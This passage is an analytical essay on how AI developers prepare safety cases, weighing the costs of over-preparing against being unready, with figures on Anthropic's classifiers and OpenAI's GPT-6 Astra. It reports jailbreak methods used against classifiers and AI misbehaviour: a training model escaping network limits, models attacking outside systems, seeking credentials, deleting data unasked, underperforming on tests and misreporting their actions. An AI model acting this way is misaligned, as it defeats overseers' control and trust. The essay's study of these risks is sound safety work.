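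If a forecast turns out too low and the company holds the finished model back, the company loses only money and time, as long as its final tests show which argument the model needs and its managers accept a much longer delay than they had planned for.

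## What over-preparing and being unready cost

How carefully a company should guard against a forecast that is too low depends on the consequences of over-preparing and of being unready. Anthropic has published enough about its ASL-3 safeguards to quantify some of the drawbacks of over-preparing. The harms of being unready are harder to measure, and many of them fall on people outside the company.

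### Computing power

Classifiers use computing power on top of what the model itself needs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a research version increased the computing power needed to answer requests by 23.7%. Anthropic released a different version with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and described the extra computing power it needed only as "moderate".

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then greatly reduced the compute its classifiers needed. Engineers first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with a single "exchange" classifier that checks each answer together with the request. This was harder to evade but used 50% more compute. Next they put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that only about a tenth of the traffic reached the larger one. Finally they replaced the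 small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no compute because the model produces that activity anyway.

| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
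| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The differences in robustness are less certain than they look, because testers found only one serious weakness in the last version and two in the exchange classifier. But the fall in cost is clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing cost of the last version at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4. A company that spends $1bn a year on answering requests would pay an extra $237m for the research version and about $10m for the last version.

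Developers who wait can avoid some of the burden that early builders bore, because Anthropic has published the method for making classifiers more efficient. But somebody had to build the less efficient classifiers and let people attack them before anyone knew how to make better ones.

### Harmless requests refused

With the research version, Claude refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. That is about 19 of the 5,000 conversations Anthropic randomly sampled, too few to be statistically significant. The newest version refused 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic.

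Wrongly blocked requests are a negligible problem for most users but a larger one for biologists. After Anthropic quickly retrained a classifier to stop new jailbreaks, the share of advanced biology questions that the classifier wrongly blocked in one test rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. If all the refusals in the newest version fell on people who make 1% of the requests, 5% of those people's requests would be refused. Anthropic exempts some organisations after checking their legitimacy and security, which probably helps a large laboratory more than a student.

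### Staff time and work that goes out of date

The cost of staff time is harder to estimate because Anthropic has not published how many hours its ASL-3 work took. The 5.2% of its staff who worked on security also protected customers' data and trade secrets, and the company would have employed many of them anyway.

Paying outsiders to attack the classifiers was probably a small part of the cost. Anthropic offers $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most dangerous questions in a field. Someone who finds one in 50 hours and receives the top payment earns $520 an hour. Sharma and colleagues estimate that their testers spent about 4,700 hours on an early version. Even if Anthropic had paid $520 for each of those hours, the total would have been about $2.5m.

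Some of this work soon went out of date. Testers got past the separate classifiers in two ways. They scattered a harmful request in pieces through a long computer program and asked the model to reassemble it, or they got the model to disguise its answers, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Four of their jailbreaks got the model to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, after an average of 27 hours' work. A company that had built such classifiers a year before it needed them would have had to replace them.

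It would not have had to start again, however, because the tools seem to stay useful longer than the finished safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues could use their existing request classifier as an exchange classifier without special training, and they kept the same methods for producing training examples and testing the result.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had been able to implement ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It was judging its own policy and gave no total cost, but the published figures for the classifiers support its conclusion. It warned that higher levels might be different. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, security against the most capable states is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The evidence that over-preparing is affordable therefore covers only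 ASL-3, and mostly its safeguards against misuse.

### While a finished model waits

A developer whose safety argument isn't ready loses revenue for as long as it holds the model back. It may never recover that revenue, because a better model usually replaces a frontier model within months. Suppose a model would have been on sale for 26 weeks and its safety argument is 20 weeks late. If its successor still arrives on time, the developer gets only six weeks of sales. It may also lose customers to a competitor, as Anthropic thinks it did by holding back its first chatbot.

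The company can sometimes limit this loss. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could use quicker measures if ASL-3 was not ready, provided they gave the same level of assurance. For instance, it could block answers on a dangerous subject or pass those questions to a weaker model. A model that is dangerous only in biology could then go on sale to programmers. This doesn't work if the company fears that the model itself will misbehave, because it can't confine that danger to one subject. If no quick measure was good enough, the policy required Anthropic to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, to delete its weights.

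### Internal use before the argument is ready

Staff often start using a model before customers can. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required access controls and monitoring for internal use, instead of the intensive attacks on safeguards that it required before general release. This is reasonable for misuse, since the company knows who its employees are, but less reassuring if the model itself might act against the company. Anthropic thought the main danger from models that can do an entry-level researcher's job was sabotage by the model inside the company, which can happen without any release.

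Outsiders can also pay for internal use, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents compromised its systems during a test.

If the company's researchers already benefit from using the finished model internally, a delayed release hurts the company less. Managers then have less reason to release the model too early, but also less reason to finish the safety argument quickly.

Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports cover an internal model if the company decides the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Williams and Freund welcome this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, and note that no other frontier company explains its decisions in such a structured way. Still, staff could use a model for months before a regular report covered it.

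### Hurried review

A company that finishes its safety argument late may shorten testing to make up the time. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Apollo Research later had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step. It thought it probably hadn't underestimated its models by much. It also doubled the interval between full tests from three months to six, partly so that teams would not rush. Testers who run out of time are more likely to miss an ability than to report one the model lacks, so rushed tests tend to err in the dangerous direction, by underestimating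 the model.

A short review of safeguards can easily miss serious weaknesses. In Cunningham and colleagues' paper, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the separate classifiers in 695,000 attempts. If testers find weaknesses independently and at a constant rate, a review with 198,000 attempts, as many as the newest version received, would have only a 2.5% chance of finding none. With a tenth as many attempts, that chance would be 69%, and the company could easily mistake a weak system for a strong one. For a short review, the real chance of missing them is probably even higher, because successful attackers usually need many hours of practice first.

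### Standards that give way

A company that isn't ready can also change its own requirements. In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that the next standard would exist before it was needed. It dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, saying that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, so keeping the promise would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than eight weeks later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

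The newsletter Obsolete argued on the day of the release that Anthropic may have abandoned one of its earliest promises. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed what the levels meant. The company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. It also denied that it could change the policy whenever it liked, noting that the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to account.

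Both sides have a point. Anthropic had thresholds for the next level, tested Opus 4 against them and recorded the change in its policy's changelog. But the original promise also covered the tests that would give early warning of ASL-4, which the new policy did not set out. Obsolete also found that the main version history on Anthropic's website did not clearly mention that Anthropic had dropped the promise.

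Anthropic made another change on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to protect against. It now excluded all insiders working for a state, as well as any employee who had continuing access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process the model's weights.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that amateurs seeking biological weapons were more likely to use a universal jailbreak than a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one. For models that could do a junior researcher's work, it worried about sabotage, which does not depend on theft.

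The reasoning is fairly convincing for biology but weaker for AI research, because a stolen model that could do a researcher's job might help a less careful developer catch up. Outside criminals can also take over an employee's account, so a standard that doesn't cover well-placed employees may protect less well against outsiders too. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have lowered the standard because it could not meet it, but outsiders had no way to check.

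On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but wrote that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required a full case that the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, a new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although its policy did not require one.

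These changes do not show bad faith, because a company may learn what a standard involves only when it tries to meet it. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to keep it on paper. They also report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly protections or even a pause. A company that already has its safeguards ready has much less to lose by reporting test results honestly.

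### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

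New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Neither law requires a developer to forecast a model's capabilities or to start preparing an argument by a certain date.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories divide risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier than any they have now, which is a kind of capability forecast. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. They also describe the protections each tier would need, and agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They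 normally have to give the EU's AI Office a full report on the model by the time they release it. The Code doesn't set a date for starting work, but a company that forecasts a higher tier in six months and has nothing under way would have trouble explaining why.

These rules would not have prevented the changes of May 2025. Under SB 53, a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which could be after the model's release. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so a state may not be able to enforce a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

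### Who pays

| Cost | What the developer bears | What others bear |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded safeguards | Staff time and computing power | Higher prices, if the developer passes the cost on |
| Wrong refusals | Some lost customers | Delays for biologists and other legitimate users |
| A finished model that waits | Lost revenue and position | Later access to a useful model |
| Internal use without an argument | Sabotage or theft | Attacks on outside systems |
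| Hurried review | Repairs and damage to its reputation | Harm from weaknesses that reviewers missed |
| Weakened standards | Loss of trust | Greater risk, especially if other companies follow |

The developer bears most of the burden of over-preparing, though outsiders bear some. If the developer is unready, the most serious harms fall on other people, unless it holds the model back and keeps it secure.

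### The ratio of the two costs

For safeguards against misuse, a rough ratio is possible if the developer counts only its own costs. Suppose a safeguards argument costs $20m to prepare, the model stays on sale for 26 weeks, and answering requests costs $20m a week. If the argument is not ready, the model waits 20 weeks and the company loses $10m in profit each week. These sums are invented, but the two rates of extra computing cost are the published ones:

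| | Classifiers add 23.7% | Classifiers add 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of over-preparing | $143m | $25m |
| Cost of being unready | $200m | $200m |
| Ratio | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Percentile to prepare for under the newsvendor rule | 58th | 89th |

A company that considers only its own costs would prepare for little more than the median with the older classifiers, and for almost the 90th percentile with the newer ones. If the weekly loss were half or twice as large, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 16. Such a company could defend a ratio in that range, but would struggle to defend one in the hundreds.

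Harm to other people can push the ratio far higher. With the cheaper classifiers, an expected harm of $27m per unready model, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of $27bn of damage, raises the ratio to nine, which justifies preparing for the 90th percentile. An expected harm of $2.3bn would justify preparing for the 99th. As Anthropic has acknowledged, nobody can yet estimate the expected damage from this kind of misuse with confidence, and reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of a hundred. A company that counts everyone's costs therefore can't defend any upper limit on the ratio.

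If the developer reliably keeps an unready model secure and unused, the ratio stays close to the developer's own. Supporters of holding the model back can therefore accept a lower percentile than people who expect the developer to relax its standards under pressure.

For trustworthiness arguments, even the developer's own ratio is unknown, because no company has published what a complete one costs.

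## Whether an argument prepared for one capability level works at another

The advice to prepare for a high forecast assumes that safety arguments are nested, meaning that an argument prepared for a high capability level also works at lower ones. The newsvendor rule depends on a similar assumption, that a seller who stocks 100 papers can also serve 60 customers. With nested arguments, a company can prepare only the most demanding one it expects to need; otherwise, it may need several. In the worked example, the cheapest plan without a checkpoint was a single trustworthiness argument ($60m) if the arguments were nested, and an inability argument plus a safeguards argument ($68m) if they were separate.

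Real arguments fall somewhere in between, because some of their claims are about a particular model and others hardly depend on it. A safeguards argument against misuse relies on roughly these claims:

| Claim | If the model is weaker than expected | If it is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows which attackers to worry about and what help they need | Holds | May fail, because the model can now help more skilled attackers |
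| The model refuses most harmful requests | Needs new tests | Needs new tests |
| Classifiers catch most of what the model doesn't refuse | Holds after retuning | Holds after retuning, unless the new dangers are outside what they look for |
| Attackers give up before they get enough help | Holds if the safeguards are as hard to beat | May fail, because attackers may need fewer answers |
| Staff can see what the model is doing and stop it in time | Usually holds | May fail if the model works faster or hides its reasoning |
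| Nobody can steal the model | Holds | May fail, because better thieves will want it |
| The model is below the next threshold | Holds | May fail |

### If the model is weaker than expected

Most of the claims survive, because a weaker model gives an attacker less. Security work carries over almost unchanged.

Refusals are the main exception. A less capable model can behave worse, as has happened with OpenAI's recent models. On OpenAI's tests with the most dangerous biology requests, GPT-6 Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time, and its weaker predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 94.3% of the time. If a company built its argument around refusals like Astra's but ended up with a model like Sol, its classifiers would have to catch more than 25 times as many unsafe answers.

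If the model is weaker than expected but still above the threshold, it needs the safeguards argument, which may not fit it. The mismatch doesn't matter if the model is so weak that an inability argument is enough, because the company can prepare one in a few weeks.

A trustworthiness argument carries over even less well, because its evidence is about how one particular model behaves. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked the decoy targets, while Sol attacked them more than half the time. Even a trustworthy model needs safeguards, because a user can get its help by lying about their intentions, and a thief could retrain it. The worked example assumes that a trustworthiness argument covers everything below it, which is therefore probably the least realistic version of nesting.

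### If the model is stronger than expected

In biology, a safeguards argument can fail at a higher capability level even if the safeguards work as well as before. At the High level, OpenAI worries mainly about a novice trying to produce a known pathogen. It expects a novice to need tailored help at many steps, so it is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer of protection. At the Critical level, it worries about an expert developing a new pathogen. An expert might need only one good design idea, in which case safeguards that occasionally let an answer through would be much less useful.

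The ASL-3 misuse protections have a similar limit. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks and long sequences of help with weapons, but not narrower jailbreaks or the release of single, commonly available facts.

How well monitoring works also depends on a model's capability. Astra controls its written reasoning better than earlier models did, and it can also do more without writing any. AISI estimated that Astra's time horizon on maths problems without written reasoning was about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems before. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has less evidence if the model needs to write less of it.

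Other monitors were harder to evade. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that could also see its actions. So a company may be able to replace the failed claim, but it has to find and test the replacement.

Staff also have to react in time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Astra needed up to 12 hours to take control of a hardened operating system. A response this slow would come too late against a model that could do the same in one hour.

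Finally, a stronger model can need a safety argument about a different kind of danger. For Astra, OpenAI had to guard against harmful cyber actions that no user had asked for, as well as misuse. It wrote that its monitoring "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase". If a company had prepared only for misuse, even good evidence would not have covered the actions that no user had asked for.

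### The inability argument for the next level

The last claim in the table, that the model is below the next threshold, is an inability argument. A safeguards argument designed for one level needs this claim unless that level is the highest. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it also had to rule out the need for ASL-4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) set out separate threat models for the two levels.

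However good a company's safeguards are, its model may exceed the capability level they were built for. The company can't know this in advance because it has to test the model itself to find out.

OpenAI relied on the same kind of claim for Astra in biology. It kept its High safeguards because Astra fell short on four tests for Critical capability:

| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | Warning level |
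|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.60 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus and the bacterial DNA it attacks evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra stayed below every warning level, mostly by a wide margin. But three of the four tests were new, and OpenAI, which had consulted 14 outside experts on their warning levels, called the levels preliminary and difficult to set. Astra also gave the first answer to get full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, though SecureBio's experts were unsure the method would work in practice. The inability argument is reasonable, but it is newer and less tested than the safeguards below it.

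Such an argument can also stop working as models become more capable. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could no longer rule out ASL-4 for AI research with its normal methods, and it relied on a survey of its employees. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought that releasing the model under ASL-3 was probably right but that the system for deciding had broken down.

Anthropic had already partly avoided this problem by committing to write sabotage reports to the higher level's standard for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to depend on difficult and subjective judgments about capability. The report on Opus 4.6 concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. If a company can make the next level's argument, it no longer needs to prove that the model is below that level. This is a good reason to over-prepare, but the company still has to show that the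 model is below the level after that.

### Putting numbers on confidence

A company could decide how far to trust an argument by estimating its confidence in each claim and combining the estimates. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries this on part of the cyber inability argument described earlier, using a method called Assurance 2.0.

One safety claim was that the company could detect a new kind of attack, which testers can't try out in advance, and take the model offline within seven days. It would have one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut down the model. The argument had seven components: evidence for each of the three steps, an assumption for each piece of evidence that made it relevant, and an assumption that there would be no delay between steps.

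If $p_i$ is the confidence in component $i$, there are two simple ways to combine the numbers:

$$\text{product} = \prod_i p_i, \qquad \text{lower bound} = 1-\sum_i (1-p_i).$$

Multiplying the confidences in the components gives the right overall confidence if the components are independent. The lower bound is more pessimistic because it subtracts the sum of all the doubts from 100%. With illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the three pieces of evidence, and further doubts about the assumptions, the product was 20%. The lower bound was below zero, so the researchers rounded it up to zero.

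To be 95% confident in this one claim, a company would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. A whole safety case is much larger. If it had 70 similar components, each would need 99.93% confidence, which seems very hard to justify for a prediction about what attackers will do next year.

These numbers probably make safety cases look worse than they are. Both methods treat every component as essential, so a thorough case with more components scores lower than a careless one. They also can't represent two independent arguments for the same claim, which would raise confidence. If all three steps depend on the same team and budget, they may tend to succeed or fail together, in which case multiplying their probabilities understates the chance that all three succeed. A model can also be harmless even if the company's argument for its safety is bad.

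Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 19 safety practitioners in which 13 had a negative view of such numbers and only one had a positive view. The inventors of Assurance 2.0 recommend using the results for comparisons and giving little weight to the absolute values.

Comparing possible improvements is still useful to a company with limited time. In the example, raising confidence in detection from 60% to 90% would increase the product by half, while raising confidence in the second step from 90% to 99% would increase it by only a tenth. If the two improvements take similar effort, the company should work on detection first.

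A safety argument prepared for a High-capability model holds only if the safeguards work against High-level misuse and the model is below Critical. Suppose a company is 95% confident of the first and 90% confident of the second. If the two are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Certainty about the safeguards would raise this to 90%, while certainty that the model is below Critical would raise it to 95%, so better capability tests could increase confidence more than better safeguards.

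### Dynamic safety cases

If a model's capabilities differ from the forecast, the company needs to know quickly which parts of its safety argument still hold. In December 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI. These link claims to measurements, so that when a measurement changes, the company can see what it has to redo.

In a dynamic safety case, the company would link the claim that Astra is below Critical in biology to the four test scores and their warning levels. If a later checkpoint scored above one of those levels, software would mark the claim as unsupported, along with every conclusion that depended on it. Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved doubt spreads in this way up to the main claim that the model is safe to release. Claims about computer security or staff access would keep their support because they don't depend on those scores.

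The company would lose its permission to release the model but keep most of its work. It could also draw this map before training to see which claims it would need for every likely model. It should start work on those claims early, whatever the forecast.

The main advantage of replacing only one branch of a safety case is speed. Barrett and colleagues allowed five days for revising the safety case. That would be far too little time for a whole case, given that Anthropic's first sabotage report took six months, but it is more plausible if the company has to replace only one branch.

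No company is known to run a full system of this kind for a frontier model, and it would be hard to build. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that a model in use produces far more evidence than staff can check, that updating the argument automatically is complicated, and that there are no common standards for managing evidence that keeps changing.

The measurements also have to cover the parts of an attack that don't involve AI, since Clymer and colleagues point out that these may get easier. If a laboratory technique becomes cheap, an inability argument can fail even though the model hasn't changed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* likewise calls for attention to a system's capabilities throughout its life.

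A dynamic case also depends on accurate measurements. A model might deliberately underperform on a test linked to a claim without being detected, as Astra can when told to. The claim could then stay marked as supported long after it had become false.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. It had just prepared a safety argument for a model of this kind, with safeguards against misuse, monitoring and evidence of good behaviour. On 28 September, it confirmed that it had cancelled the release.

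GPT-6.1 Astra was better than the earlier version at long, complex tasks and less prone to giving up when a task got hard, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also misreported what it had done, and internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier version, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

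Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and telling users about its actions. She described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and getting it to persist through obstacles.

These problems are all unrelated to crossing a capability threshold, so OpenAI could have forecast the model's abilities perfectly and still prepared the wrong argument. OpenAI had called alignment its "primary lever" against misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra, with monitoring as an additional layer. If the next model behaves worse, the main support for that argument weakens, even if every other safeguard is unchanged.

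GPT-6 Astra had behaved much better than Sol on most of OpenAI's tests. For example, when they met a barrier such as an access error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of tests and Astra in 19%. Someone extending that trend would have expected GPT-6.1 to do better still, and would have had no warning of a problem.

This is only one case, and the press accounts give no test scores, so outsiders can't judge how much worse the model was. OpenAI may also have raised its standards after a summer of incidents. Still, Jain's trade-off suggests the problem could recur. If training a model to persist makes it both more capable and more likely to overstep, capability and bad behaviour may rise together.

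### Forecasting behaviour as well as ability

A company that takes this seriously needs a forecast with two dimensions. For each capability level, it has to estimate the chance that the model will behave well enough for the prepared argument to hold:

| Finished model | Behaves as hoped | Oversteps or misreports its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Below High | Inability argument | Inability argument, though the model may be a poor product |
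| High | Safeguards argument | Safeguards argument, with tighter limits on what the model can do alone |
| Critical | Safeguards and trustworthiness | Hold the model back and retrain it |

The 90th percentile is less useful here because models don't fall on a single scale from less to more demanding. A badly behaved model of middling capability can be harder to defend than a well-behaved one near the top, and choosing a higher percentile of capability doesn't address that.

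The worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the arguments are nested, so that a company can prepare a trustworthiness argument for $60m and be covered at every level. Now add a chance $b$ that the model behaves too badly for that argument to hold. The company then has to start whichever argument the model's capability calls for after training ends, at an average cost of $137.2m. Its expected cost is

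$$60 + 137.2\,b$$

in millions of dollars. With a 30% chance of bad behaviour, this comes to $101m. Preparing only the safeguards argument still costs $66m, if those safeguards don't depend on the model's good behaviour. The trustworthiness argument stops being the cheapest plan once $b$ passes 4.4%.

If the arguments are separate, early work on the trustworthiness argument is useful only if the company ends up needing that argument and the model behaves well. With a 30% chance of bad behaviour, the company should start the work early only if the chance of needing the argument is above about 19%, compared with 13% before.

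These figures leave out an important benefit of early work on trustworthiness. That work includes changes to training, which could make bad behaviour less likely. If the company waits to see how the model behaves, it may have to retrain it. A company should therefore value the training work separately from writing the argument, and may want to start the training work much earlier.

Behaviour is also harder to forecast than ability before training starts, because there is no equivalent of a scaling formula for it. Once a checkpoint exists, a company can try a simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to its last step, and had GPT-6 Astra take over. Another model simulated the tools, and a monitor graded Astra's actions. The monitor flagged 34 cases of behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such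 as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 for Sol.

The simulated tasks are closer to real use than most tests, but Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The total number of flags can also hide a category that gets worse. Astra had fewer flags overall than Sol, but it searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

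Small changes in the instructions can also change a model's behaviour a lot. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where it appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. So a forecast of behaviour is incomplete unless it specifies how people will use the model.

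Because this evidence comes late, the company should decide beforehand what it will do if the results are bad. It could keep an older model on sale, as OpenAI could with GPT-6 Astra. It may also be able to reuse some of the work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI hopes to build later GPT-6 models on the same base. Both options reduce what the company loses by holding a model back, which makes it more likely to do so.

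Setting a limit in advance would also help. After Astra proved harder to monitor than Sol, OpenAI said it would not accept further losses in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify the limit.
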